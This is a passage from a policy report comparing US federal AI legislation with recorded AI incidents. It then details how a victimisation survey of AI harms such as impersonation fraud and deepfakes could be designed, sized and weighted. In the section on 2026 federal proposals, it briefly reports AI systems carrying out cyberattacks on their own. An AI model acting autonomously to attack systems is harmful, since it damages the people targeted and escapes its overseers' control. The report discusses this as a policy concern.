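A ban needs stronger evidence, because it also affects children who come to no harm and some who may benefit. On the same day, the governor vetoed a stricter bill, arguing that it might unintentionally stop minors from using such products at all. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes the GUARD Act, a bill Congress has since considered that would force chatbots to verify users' ages. As introduced, it would also bar minors from AI companions. To judge whether this ban would do more good than harm, legislators would need to know how many children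 such chatbots harm and how many they help.

California's law will produce some data from July 2027, when companies must start reporting how often they refer users to crisis services. The law doesn't require them to report how many users they have, so a higher count could mean more distress, better detection or more users.

Children's safety has remained one of the easier AI subjects to legislate on. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists risks to children's mental health among the common themes of state bills, along with automated decisions and worst-case catastrophes. In a spring survey, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 43 percent of respondents thought the current Congress was likely to pass online protections for children, but only 11 percent thought it was likely to pass a federal AI framework.

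Recorded incidents moved in the same direction as the laws. According to TIME, reports of harmful interactions between people and AI, including cases of "ChatGPT psychosis", rose in 2025. The same news stories probably influenced both the laws and the incident databases, so the shared trend doesn't show that legislators were following the databases.

### What federal documents cover and what incidents show

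To compare law with harm more broadly, researchers need to sort both into the same categories. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 enacted and proposed federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. A language model recorded which of 24 types of risk each document mentioned, and whether the document described specific measures in detail. The table shows eight of these risk types.

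| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Weak security of AI systems and attacks on them | 332 | 73 |
| AI that isn't capable or robust enough | 261 | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 | 10 |
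| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Fraud makes up a much larger share of the incident record than of the risks mentioned in federal documents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the AI Incident Database into similar categories, attributes 35 percent of incidents to malicious actors. Of those 426 incidents, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, about 27 percent of the whole record. Fraud appears in 23 percent of the federal documents, but the average document mentions nearly four risks, so fraud accounts for only 6 percent of all 2,628 risk mentions.

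Twice as many documents mention the security of AI systems as mention fraud, but the gap is smaller for detailed coverage: 73 documents cover security in detail and 62 cover fraud. Many of the references to security are only a sentence or two long.

Existing law explains part of the remaining difference. Fraud is illegal whether or not it involves AI, and the collection excludes most general laws. Congress may therefore have less reason to write a new law against AI fraud than to set security standards for AI models, which older laws cover less fully. Congress has also acted directly on one harm common in the databases. The Take It Down Act, which the House passed 409 to 2, targets the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

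The documents don't closely follow expert opinion either. Hung and colleagues compared them with the views of 272 experts, who rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk. The typical expert considered finance and insurance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 20 percent of the documents that covered fraud mentioned finance. Public administration appeared in more than half of the documents in every broad area of risk, though experts generally considered it less vulnerable. Congress and the president have direct control over federal agencies, so rules for the government's own use of AI may be easier to write.

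These comparisons are approximate. The collection counts a bill that never passed the same as a law in force. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which produced the classifications with a language model, warns that the model tended to mark a risk as covered wherever a document used governance-related language. The incident database contains many deepfake scams partly because newspapers readily report them.

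### The federal proposals of 2026

In 2026 Congress turned its attention to the most capable AI models, partly because of one model's hacking abilities. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft law on frontier AI in June. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had motivated her to support it. The event she cited was a demonstration of ability, not an incident in which someone had been harmed.

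In July the two introduced part of this framework as the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits, report incidents and assess catastrophic risks, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Public worry alone can't explain the timing, because Pew had already found in February that 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. A plausible explanation is that worry made politicians willing to act and the announcement gave them an occasion, but the main evidence for this is one politician's account of her own motives.

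Alarm in Congress grew in September. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* links it to attacks that AI systems carried out on their own, and reports that OpenAI was urging congressional offices to act. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill. The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation.

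By early December there were three major proposals, none of them law, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
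- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

All three focus on what a future model might do. They would probably do little for someone who loses money to a voice-cloning scam, because scammers can use older and cheaper tools.

### Neglect or precaution

The mismatch could mean that lawmakers are neglecting ordinary victims. People harmed by fraud or a wrong decision about their benefits rarely contact a legislator, and many don't know that AI was involved. The laws on companion chatbots followed deaths that the press covered heavily, and parents were willing to testify. A harm with as many victims but no such witnesses might not have led to a law.

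Lawmakers may instead be taking reasonable precautions. They can't wait for incidents if the first serious one might be irreversible, and a law takes time to pass. Hung and colleagues found that some federal measures took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment, including one that took 664 days. METR's estimate of how fast AI abilities advance suggests that a bill written for today's models could be out of date before it takes effect.

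Precaution explains the proposals of late 2026 much better than it explains the earlier documents. Only 38 of those 684 documents mentioned AI pursuing goals of its own, and only nine mentioned the risks of AI agents interacting with one another. Both counts should have been higher if fear of unprecedented disaster had guided federal policy at the time. The risks they mentioned most often were weak security, failures of governance, unreliable systems and competitive pressure. They neglected several unprecedented dangers and some common harms.

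It is hard to prove from incident counts that policymakers are neglecting AI harms, because the counts don't show how well existing institutions handle them. Congress is right to focus on other things if police and banks already deal effectively with AI fraud under existing law, but not if victims rarely get their money back and nobody investigates.

Governments can also act on both kinds of harm. Xavier would combine his advance triggers for emerging harms with immediate safeguards against documented ones. But committees have limited time, and a politician who must choose between a bill on catastrophic risk and one on everyday harm has to compare very different kinds of evidence. The evidence on catastrophe consists of tests and expert judgement. Victims of everyday harm could be counted directly, but legislators have mostly had to rely on news stories and testimony from a few families.

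## How a victimisation survey of AI harms would be built

To count the victims of everyday AI harms directly, researchers would have to ask a representative sample of people what has happened to them. If they also asked victims whether they had reported the harm, and everyone how worried they were, they could compare worry, victimisation and reporting in the same people. This could settle several of the disputes about why these measures disagree. The designers of the crime surveys in the United States and in England and Wales have already dealt with most of the practical problems, and their manuals explain their choices.

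### Asking about the harm first and AI second

It is better to ask people whether a particular thing happened, and then ask only those who say yes whether AI played a part, as Cubitt and colleagues did in their survey of Australian teenagers. Opening with "Has AI harmed you in the past year?" would get poor answers. A woman who lost £500 to a caller posing as her son might say no because she doesn't know that software produced the voice, while a man who found a chatbot annoying might say yes.

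Asking in this order also measures how common the same harm is without AI. Suppose impersonation fraud affects 2 percent of adults in each of two years, while the share of cases involving AI rises from 10 to 40 percent. AI-enabled fraud has quadrupled, from 0.2 to 0.8 percent of adults, but the total share of adults affected has not changed. A survey that asked only about AI fraud would show the fourfold rise but miss the unchanged total, so readers would not see that criminals might simply have changed their tools.

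### Questions that describe events

Crime surveys begin with screening questions to find out whether a respondent has suffered each type of crime. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which is responsible for the crime survey in England and Wales, is testing new screening questions. Its researchers interviewed 28 people about how they think about crime and found that they used "theft" and "robbery" interchangeably. The new questions therefore describe events, such as someone getting into the respondent's home without permission. "Deepfake" and "voice cloning" would probably cause similar confusion, so an AI survey should ask about a fake video or a call in a copied voice.

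Small changes in wording can alter the results. Before the pandemic, interviewers asked whether anyone had threatened respondents in a way that frightened them. In 2020 they began asking about harassment and intimidation too, and recorded more offences, but ONS couldn't tell whether offences had really increased. It later went back to the old wording. Designers of an AI survey should test their questions before the first wave and then change them as little as possible, even as the technology changes. Questions about events should need fewer changes, because "pretended to be someone else" will still make sense when criminals use new software.

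Fraud needs an extra rule because so many people receive scam messages. In England and Wales, a respondent counts as a fraud victim only if the offender specifically intended to defraud them. If the offender contacted them, they must also have responded in some way, such as by clicking a link. Someone who deletes a fake bank email is therefore not a victim, but a person is a victim if a thief uses their card details, even without contacting them. The same rule would keep exposure to AI scams separate from victimisation.

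Enock, Johansson and colleagues (2023) did not use such rules in *Tracking experiences of online harms and attitudes towards online safety interventions*. They asked 4,012 people in Britain how often they had seen or directly received online content that they considered harmful. Two thirds had seen some, and 29 percent had received some. These figures are useful for measuring exposure, but they can't be turned into a yearly rate of victimisation because respondents decided for themselves what was harmful, the question set no start date, and the possible answers included "many times" and "occasionally".

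### Fixing the period and correcting for telescoping

Even when a survey's period has a clear start date, people sometimes place older events inside it, an error called telescoping. A frightening call 14 months ago may feel as if it happened within the last year. If 2 percent of people fall victim each year, and one in five of the previous year's victims wrongly reports the old incident, the survey will show a rate of nearly 2.4 percent.

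The American survey corrects for this by interviewing people repeatedly. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' 2025 filing, *National Crime Victimization Survey*, interviewers ask about the previous six months and return to the same address every six months, for seven interviews in all. They can then check whether a respondent has already reported the same crime, a method called bounding. The first interview has no earlier one to check against, so until 2006 the bureau left first interviews out of its estimates. It now includes them with a statistical adjustment.

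If people report 24 frauds per 1,000 in their first interview and 20 per 1,000 in later ones, analysts can make a simple adjustment by multiplying the first figure by 20/24. This assumes that telescoping explains the whole difference. But the bureau warns that repeated interviews can also tire respondents and so lead them to report fewer crimes. If fatigue caused half of the drop, the true rate would be 22 per 1,000, and the adjusted figure of 20 would be too low.

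People remember the previous six months better than the previous twelve, but fewer of them will have been harmed in the shorter period. A sample of 10,000 that would include 200 victims over a year would include only about 100 over six months. Interviewers in England and Wales ask about the previous twelve months, and in the new design every screening question repeats the start date. ONS considered offering an online calendar to help people remember, but an earlier test had found that such a calendar confused them.

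For AI, a twelve-month recall period is probably the better choice, because many of the harms are rare. Researchers should interview at least some of the same people again. ONS plans to leave at least 13 months between interviews so that the two recall periods can't overlap. The survey will miss any incident that falls in the gap, but people won't be able to correctly report the same incident in both interviews.

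### Repeated and overlapping incidents

Some victims suffer the same harm many times, which can distort an estimate of the number of incidents. Suppose 3,000 respondents represent 50 million adults, so each represents about 16,700 people. Fifty-nine victims report one incident each, and one woman says her former partner has posted fake images of her 300 times. Her answer adds about 5 million incidents to the national estimate, while the other 59 victims together add about 1 million.

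The American survey limits this effect by counting at most ten incidents in such a series, and the interviewer records details of only the most recent one. With this limit, the woman would add about 167,000 incidents instead of 5 million. The estimate would be more stable but would leave out most of the incidents she suffered. *Methods for Counting High-Frequency Repeat Victimizations in the National Crime Victimization Survey* found that people who reported very frequent violence tended to be adults attacked at work, women attacked by their partners, and young people attacked at school. A low limit therefore reduces the apparent share of violence that these groups suffer.

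Prevalence, the share of people harmed, counts each victim once, so someone targeted with a single fake image counts the same as someone abused daily for a year. An AI survey should therefore also publish the number of incidents and the share of victims harmed repeatedly.

Respondents should give an exact number of incidents where possible. ONS considered offering ranges, such as "3 to 5 times", but earlier tests had shown that people whose number was near the edge of a range didn't know which range to choose. In its new design, respondents who don't know the number can give their best estimate. If they can't estimate, the survey counts one incident.

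A single incident can also involve several harms. A caller with a cloned voice might threaten a man, take his money and later use his bank details. Interviewers in England and Wales currently tell respondents to leave out anything they have already mentioned, which can hide the most serious part. ONS is testing a design in which people can report every part and then answer "Did any of these incidents take place at the same time?" The software can combine the answers into one incident and select the most serious offence for detailed questions.

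### A module on impersonation fraud

These choices can be combined in a short set of questions. A module on impersonation fraud for interviews in January 2027 might run:

1. Since 1 January 2026, has anyone tricked you, or tried to trick you, by pretending to be someone else? They may have pretended to be a relative, your bank or a famous person, for example.
2. What happened? (I sent money or goods / I gave personal or account details / I replied or followed a link, but gave them nothing / I did not respond.) Choose more than one answer only if these were separate incidents.
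3. Not counting times when you did not respond, how many times has this happened since 1 January 2026? If you are not sure, what is your best estimate?
4. Thinking of the most recent time, how much money did you lose at first, and how much have you got back?
5. Was any part of it made with AI, such as a copied voice, a fake video or a written message? (Yes / No / Not sure.)
6. How do you know? (My bank or the police told me / The offender told me / I checked with the person they pretended to be / It looked or sounded artificial / I am guessing / Another reason.)
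7. Did you report it to the police, your bank, a website or app, or anyone else?
8. In the past four weeks, how many times have you felt worried that someone might trick you in this way?

Everyone would answer the questions about being tricked and about recent worry. Only people who had responded to the offender would answer the rest, so the module would take most respondents less than a minute.

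The question about money asks for the loss before and after any refund, because refunds make a large difference. In the year to March 2025, the survey for England and Wales found about 4.2 million frauds, of which around 3 million involved a loss, according to ONS. Victims got all their money back in 2.1 million cases, so a survey that asked only about the final loss would count about 900,000 losses instead of about 3 million. Both figures are useful, since a refund shifts the loss to a bank but does not remove it.

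The list of reasons for suspecting AI separates strong evidence from weak. If a grandmother phones her grandson and learns that he never called her, she knows that someone impersonated him, but not whether the caller used software or was good at imitating voices.

The worry question counts recent episodes of worry, as research on fear of crime suggests it should. But it comes after the questions about harm, which is a problem because someone who has just described losing £2,000 is likely to remember worrying about it. Researchers could put the worry question first for a random half of the sample. If that half reported less worry, the difference would show how much the earlier questions had affected the answers.

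### When victims can't tell whether AI was involved

Many victims will choose "not sure", and researchers have to decide what to do with them. Suppose that 100 victims answer the question about AI, and 26 say yes, 54 say no and 20 are unsure. If none of the unsure cases involved AI, the share is 26 percent. If all of them did, it is 46 percent. Without more evidence, the honest result is a range:

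yes / all victims ≤ share involving AI ≤ (yes + unsure) / all victims

Suppose 2 percent of adults were victims of impersonation fraud and, of every 100 victims, 26 said AI was involved and 20 were unsure. Then between 0.52 and 0.92 percent of adults were victims of impersonation fraud involving AI, depending on how many of the unsure cases involved it. Cubitt and colleagues counted unsure respondents as "no", so they published only the bottom of the range. Leaving out the unsure cases would give 26 out of 80, or 32.5 percent of victims, but this assumes that AI was as common in those cases as in the others. It may have been more common, because a good fake is hard to recognise.

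The range accounts for people who were unsure, but not for wrong answers from people who said yes or no. If 10 of the 26 people who said yes had guessed wrong, the bottom of the range would fall to 16 percent. If some of those who said no had failed to notice a cloned voice, the top would rise above 46 percent. Researchers could also publish a stricter figure that includes only cases confirmed by a bank, the police or the offender.

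Ranges also help readers avoid inferring false trends. Suppose that a year later 36 victims say yes, 54 say no and 10 are unsure. The share who say yes has risen by ten points, but the top of the range is still 46 percent, so people may only have become better at recognising AI. Official reports have the same problem. The City of London Police received 193 fraud reports in which victims mentioned AI in 2024–25 and 956 in 2025–26, according to Sims, and the reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Criminals probably did use more AI, but victims had also heard more about it, and we can't tell from the reports how much each contributed to the rise.

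### How many people to ask

The number of interviews depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a simple random sample, the number needed to estimate a prevalence p with a margin of error e is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

A survey would need about 3,000 respondents to estimate a prevalence of 2 percent to within half a percentage point at the usual 95 percent confidence level (z = 1.96). It would find around 60 victims.

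Detecting a change takes many more interviews, because both years' estimates contain random error. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂, each wave needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise in the share of people harmed from 2 to 2.5 percent would take about 13,800 respondents per wave, even though such a rise would mean a quarter more victims.

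Real surveys need larger samples than these formulas suggest. The American survey selects groups of four neighbouring homes to save travel. Neighbours tend to have similar experiences, so four such interviews provide less information than four from different towns. Weighting the answers to match the population also adds random error. Statisticians express the combined loss of precision as a design effect and multiply the sample size from the formulas by it. The table uses an invented design effect of 1.5.

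| Aim | Simple random sample | With a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a prevalence of 2% to within half a point | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Detect a rise from 2% to 2.5% between two waves | 13,800 per wave | 20,700 per wave |
| Estimate AI's share of cases to within five points, if it is about 26% | 14,800 | 22,200 |

The sample in the last row is large because only victims can answer the question about AI. The estimate needs about 296 victims, and only one respondent in 50 is a victim. Combining several years of data would help. The American survey combines three years of interviews to produce precise figures for violent crime in the 22 largest states. But for AI, a three-year average would hide much of the change that policymakers want to see.

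### False reports of rare harms

A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't remove wrong answers. Wrong answers distort the estimate most when a harm is rare, because far more people could wrongly say yes than could wrongly say no.

Two figures describe how accurate a question is. Sensitivity is the share of real victims who say yes, and specificity is the share of everyone else who say no. Suppose that a harm has affected 2 percent of people, and that the question has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. Out of 10,000 respondents:

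- 200 are victims, of whom 160 say yes;
- 9,800 are not victims, of whom 196 say yes.

The survey counts 356 respondents (3.56 percent) as victims, nearly double the true figure. Although it classifies almost everyone correctly, 55 percent of the reports of harm are false.

If researchers know the sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the result:

true prevalence = (observed prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

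Here the corrected prevalence is (0.0356 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or 2 percent. But the correction depends heavily on the assumed specificity. If researchers assumed 99 percent instead of 98, they would estimate a prevalence of 3.2 percent, and if they assumed 97 percent, they would estimate 0.7 percent. Below about 96.4 percent, the formula gives a negative prevalence.

False reports also make trends harder to see. With the same sensitivity and specificity, a real rise from 2 to 2.5 percent would appear as a rise from 3.56 to 3.95 percent. Detecting this smaller change from a higher baseline would take about 37,300 people per wave instead of 13,800.

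The best-known example of the problem is a dispute over how often Americans use guns to defend themselves. *Defensive Gun Uses* reports estimates from 108,000 a year, based on the national victimisation survey, to 2.5 million, based on smaller telephone surveys. David Hemenway argued in 1997 that false reports could explain the high figures. According to Harvard School of Public Health's *Gun Threats and Self-Defense Gun Use*, he drew on the theory epidemiologists use for rare diseases and concluded that claims of many millions of uses a year were invalid.

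The United States had roughly 190 million adults at the time, so 2.5 million was about 1.3 percent. If 13 in every 1,000 respondents wrongly said yes, a telephone survey would produce the whole estimate even if nobody had used a gun in self-defence. Defenders of the high figure replied that people had reason to hide real cases, because many involved illegal gun possession. That could make the national survey's figure too low, but it doesn't rule out false reports in the telephone surveys.

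The telephone surveys asked everyone about defensive gun use, while the national survey asked only people who had first described a crime against them and used repeated interviews to exclude old events. A survey of AI harms can copy both features of the national survey. It can also ask for a short description of each incident, as interviewers in England and Wales do, so that trained staff can decide whether it meets the definition.

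Suppose this check removes three quarters of the 196 false reports and wrongly rejects 8 of the 160 true ones. That leaves 49 false reports and 152 true ones, so the observed prevalence is 2.01 percent. The total is nearly correct partly by luck, because the remaining false reports roughly offset the victims the survey missed. But the share of false reports has fallen from 55 to 24 percent, so descriptions of the victims and their losses are much more reliable.

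Researchers can estimate sensitivity by interviewing people whose bank has confirmed a fraud and counting how many mention it. Specificity is harder to measure, because nobody has a list of people who have definitely not suffered a harm. One method is to reinterview some of the people who reported a harm and ask to see a message or a bank statement. The American survey already reinterviews a sample of households to check its interviewers' work and estimate how many crimes they missed.

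Comparing survey estimates with official records works less well for very rare events. In a survey of 31,000 people in England and Wales, each respondent represents roughly 1,600 adults, so the 956 fraud reports that mentioned AI correspond to less than one respondent. If one person wrongly claimed to have made such a report, the survey's estimate would exceed the official count.

### Reaching people whom web panels miss

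Online panels are cheap, but they include only people who have signed up to answer surveys online. That is a serious weakness in a study of fraud, because a cloned voice can reach someone who has only a landline. Suppose the panel misses 10 percent of adults, and 6 percent of this group fall victim to telephone fraud, compared with 2 percent of everyone else. The true prevalence is 2.4 percent, but the panel will give an estimate of about 2 percent, however many people it includes.

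The national crime surveys start from lists of addresses. In England and Wales, an interviewer visits a selected address and interviews one adult chosen at random, with no substitutes. In the United States, interviewers try to speak to every member of the household aged 12 or over. They make the first contact in person and conduct most later interviews by telephone.

A random sample can still be biased if many people refuse to take part. The response rate in England and Wales was 64 percent before the pandemic, 42 percent in the year to March 2023 and 48 percent in the year to March 2026, according to ONS's *User guide to crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026). In 2022 the survey lost its official accreditation because of concerns about the quality of its data, though it later regained it. Weighting can correct for having too few young men in the sample, but not for missing victims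 who are too ashamed to take part, unless they differ from other people in some way the researchers have recorded.

Researchers can also interview extra people from groups that a national sample would barely cover. The Ada Lovelace Institute did this in its British survey of attitudes to AI, which included 962 people with poor digital skills and 1,319 with a monthly income below £1,500. The extra interviews let researchers estimate results for each group separately. They then weight the responses so that these groups do not count for too much in the national figure.

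Interviewing adults at home would miss some victims of AI harm. Household surveys leave out residents of care homes, who may be attractive targets for fraud. ONS now surveys children aged 10 to 15 online, selecting them from health service records. ONS says that victims of sexual and domestic violence often don't tell an interviewer in their home about it, so it relies on questions that respondents complete themselves. A survey of AI harms should give respondents the same privacy when it asks about sexual deepfakes.

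### What a survey can and can't measure

A household survey works best for harms that victims notice, can describe and survive.

| Harm | How well a survey can measure it | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and other fraud | Well, apart from AI's exact share | Bank and police records |
| Online abuse and threats | Well, if people can answer in private | Platforms' records of complaints |
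| Fake images or recordings of a person | Well, if the victim knows about them | Searches for fakes that victims have never seen |
| Unfair automated decisions | Partly | Audits or linked records |
| Bad advice from chatbots | Partly | Conversations that respondents agree to share |
| Deaths | Not at all | Death records and coroners' findings |
| Harm to courts, elections or other institutions | Not at all | Studies of the institutions themselves |
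| Rare catastrophes | Not at all | Tests of AI systems and studies of near misses |

Unfair decisions are hard to measure in a survey because one person's experience rarely reveals them. A survey can ask people whether they applied for a job, whether the employer rejected them and whether anyone told them software was involved. But a rejected applicant can't see how the software treated other people.

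An audit can show whether hiring software discriminates by race. Researchers might send employers 1,000 pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If the software shortlists 30 percent of applicants with typically white names and 22 percent of those with typically Black names, the difference can't come from their qualifications. The audit doesn't show how many real people this affects, but a survey can help to estimate that. If 50,000 Black applicants applied to employers that use the software, and the audit's result holds for all of them, about 4,000 missed a place on a shortlist because of their names.

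Researchers could also study decisions by linking survey responses to official records. With a respondent's permission, they could look up a benefits claim in the agency's files and see whether software had flagged it and whether an official later reversed the decision. This would identify even people who did not know that AI was involved, but it depends on the agency keeping such records and being willing to share them.

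Crime surveys leave out homicide because they rely on interviews with victims, and a survey of AI harms would miss deaths for the same reason. Bereaved relatives could describe some cases, but too few to estimate how common such deaths are. If a harm affects one person in 100,000 each year, a survey of 30,000 people has about a one in four chance of including at least one victim.

Businesses need a separate survey. Britain's Home Office has run a survey of crime against businesses since 2012, and a similar one could measure what AI fraud costs them. It wouldn't show whether fake evidence had damaged trust in the courts.

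### A new survey or a module in an existing one

A new survey could cover every harm in the table that people can report, including those that aren't crimes. It would be expensive, though, and its first results would have no earlier figures for comparison. Adding questions to an existing survey costs less, but the choice of survey affects what the questions can measure.

| Survey | People interviewed | Main advantage | Main drawback |
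|---|---|---|---|
| US crime survey | About 226,000 in 2023 | Repeated interviews correct for telescoping | Designed mainly for violent and property crime |
| Crime survey for England and Wales | 31,350 in the year to March 2026 | Already has detailed questions about fraud | Already very long |
| Australian cybercrime survey | 10,593 in 2025 | Repeated every year and covers many online harms | Relies on online panels |
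| British survey of attitudes to AI | 3,513 in 2024 | Random sample, with questions on worry and trust | Too few victims |

In 2001 the Bureau of Justice Statistics added questions about computer crime, including viruses, online fraud and threats by email, to the American survey. It removed them in 2004 because small samples had made the results unreliable, and replaced them with questions about identity theft. From 2008 it also ran a supplement on identity theft, which later became the survey's only measure of the crime and was due to run every two years. *The Future of the NCVS* mentions further supplements on stalking and fraud. A supplement on AI harms would fit this pattern, but two years is a long gap between results for a technology that changes so fast.

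England and Wales offer a more encouraging example. Interviewers began asking about fraud and computer misuse in October 2015, at first with half of the sample. They asked the new questions after those on traditional crimes to keep answers to the older questions comparable with earlier years. ONS published its first estimates in July 2016 and added fraud to its main crime figures in January 2017. By September 2017 it had two full years of data and could compare them. On the same timetable, an AI module that started in April 2027 would allow its first yearly comparison in 2029.

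At 2 percent prevalence, a sample of 31,350 would include about 630 victims. A sample of that size is enough to detect a rise to 2.5 percent, even with a design effect of 1.5, provided there are few false reports, but half that sample would not be enough.

However, the survey is changing. According to ONS's *Improving crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026), a trial of an online version was due in October 2026, with first results expected in spring 2027. ONS says earlier research found that the online format could work for most people, who have suffered no crime or have simple experiences to report. People with several overlapping incidents may still need an interviewer. ONS also found that changes to its questions in April 2025 caused part of an apparent rise in anti-social behaviour. If an AI module started during such changes, researchers might not be able to tell a real trend from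 an effect of the new format.

The Australian survey could produce results sooner. Voce and Morgan found that 7.1 percent of respondents, about 750 people, had been impersonated online in the past year. Adding one question to the survey could show what share of these cases involved AI, with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. That margin covers only random error, so the result could still be wrong if people on online panels differ from other Australians.

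The British survey of attitudes to AI has the opposite problem. Its sample is good, but if 2 percent of people had experienced impersonation fraud, it would include only about 70 victims. That is too few to follow a trend, though a module in the survey could still show whether victims were much more worried than other people.

The cheapest useful step would be to add the questions about whether AI was used, and how the victim knows, to the detailed form that fraud victims in England and Wales already complete. Only fraud victims would answer them, and the screening questions would stay the same, so the existing crime figures would remain comparable over time. This would cover only fraud. A government would have to pay for a new survey to measure bad advice from chatbots or unfair automated decisions, because neither is normally a crime.

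## Using survey results to set governance priorities

A new survey of AI harms would be worth funding only if its results changed what governments do. The closest test of this is the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which began asking about fraud and computer misuse in October 2015.

### What happened when a survey began counting fraud

In the year to September 2016, the survey's usual questions, which covered crimes such as violence, theft and criminal damage, counted 6.2 million crimes. According to ONS, new questions added 3.6 million frauds and 2.0 million computer misuse offences, bringing the total to 11.8 million. The share of adults who had been victims of at least one crime rose from about 15% to 22%. These increases came from asking about more types of crime, not from a rise in crime, and ONS warned readers not to compare the new total with earlier ones. The new results showed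 that fraud was the crime people experienced most often.

Fraud's share has grown since then. In the year to June 2026, ONS estimated 4.5 million frauds among 9.7 million crimes, or 46 percent. Fraud was 34 percent higher than in the year to March 2017, while computer misuse was 54 percent lower. An official who grouped both as "cybercrime" would have missed these opposite trends.

Police resources were slow to follow. In 2022, six years after the first estimates, the House of Commons Justice Committee noted that fraud made up about 40 percent of crime but received only about 2 percent of police funding. The following year, the government promised 400 new specialist posts. Help for victims has lagged too. The Police Foundation's *Victims of fraud in England suffer significant health challenges* (2026) reports clear gaps in support services, based on a survey of hundreds of victims in two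 police force areas.

The gap between 40 and 2 percent could have causes other than neglect. Banks refund many frauds, the offender is often abroad, and a bank can block a suspicious payment more easily than a police officer can trace it. Some of the government's response also came from outside the police. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most people whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer. Consumer groups had campaigned for that change and banks had published their own figures on losses, so the survey wasn't the only reason for it. The precedent suggests that a survey can quickly change what a government knows, but that budgets may take much longer to change.

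Surveys probably have more influence when a government sets a target that depends on them. The British government wants to halve violence against women and girls within a decade, and ONS has produced a combined survey measure of domestic abuse, sexual victimisation and stalking to track its progress. In the year to March 2026, 12.8 percent of women and girls aged 16 and over had experienced at least one of the three. Voters can use this figure to hold ministers to the target, but only if the survey questions stay the same. The survey's estimate of domestic abuse rose from 7.8 to 9.6 percent of people in one year, and ONS thinks changes to the questionnaire probably affected the size of the increase.

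### Weighing unlike harms

A simple count gives a refunded card payment the same importance as a stabbing. To add up unlike harms, researchers give each type a harm weight, a number for how serious one case is:

total harm = number of cases × harm weight

The Cambridge Crime Harm Index takes its weights from sentencing guidelines. Where the guidelines' starting point is a prison sentence, the weight is the length of that sentence in days, according to the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index?* The starting point for homicide in England and Wales is 15 years, so one homicide scores 5,475 (15 × 365). An offence with a starting point of two days would have to happen more than 2,700 times to count as much as one homicide. The index doesn't use the sentences that judges actually pass, because those depend heavily on the offender's previous convictions.

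Criminal sentences are a poor basis for weighting many AI harms. A wrongful decision about someone's benefits is rarely a crime, so it would usually have no score. Sentences also reflect blame, not just harm. A man who deliberately steals £500 may go to prison, while a careless software error that costs a family £5,000 may lead to no charges.

In *Developing a harm index for individual victims of cybercrime*, Voce and Morgan (2025) based their weights on victims' answers to the 2023 round of the Australian cybercrime survey, which asked about 34 possible practical, social, financial, legal and health effects. They scored each of 17 types of cybercrime by how many of its victims suffered each effect and how badly.

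A count of financial losses would leave out most of the harm in these results. Eighty-two percent of victims lost no money in their most recent incident, yet Voce and Morgan attribute 71 percent of all the harm to this group. The 18 percent who lost money suffered nearly twice as much harm per person.

Harm was also unevenly spread. 10.9 percent of victims accounted for 57.7 percent of it, so the average person in this group suffered about 11 times as much as the average victim outside it. Voce and Morgan recommend prioritising people who have been victims of several types of cybercrime. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *New research measures cybercrime-related harm* adds that the index could show whether prevention is reducing harm over time.

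Victims with higher scores were more likely to report to the police, which Voce and Morgan take as evidence that the index works. It is good evidence that the index ranks harms sensibly. But adding up scores also requires that a score of 20 represent twice as much harm as a score of 10, and reporting rates can't show that.

The index has no separate score for deepfakes either. It includes them under impersonation, where only 7 of the 235 victims said someone had made fake videos or photos of them, according to Voce and Morgan. Most of the others had suffered hacked accounts or fake profiles, so the impersonation score is a poor guide to the harm deepfakes cause. Researchers would have to combine several years of data to produce a reliable weight for deepfakes.

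The general public could also help set the weights. According to the *Working Paper on the Qld Crime Harm Index* (2024), Queensland's police commissioned researchers to study how the state's residents experience the harms of different crimes and to develop a tool for setting police priorities. Asking the general public gives a say to taxpayers who have never been victims, but they may misjudge harms they know only from the news.

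### How the weights can change the ranking

Suppose a country has 50 million adults, and a survey measures three AI harms over a year. All figures here are invented.

| Harm | Share of adults | Victims | Weight | Weighted total | Total if the deepfake weight is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation fraud | 1% | 500,000 | 2 | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
| Sexual deepfakes | 0.2% | 100,000 | 20 | 2.0 million | 0.8 million |
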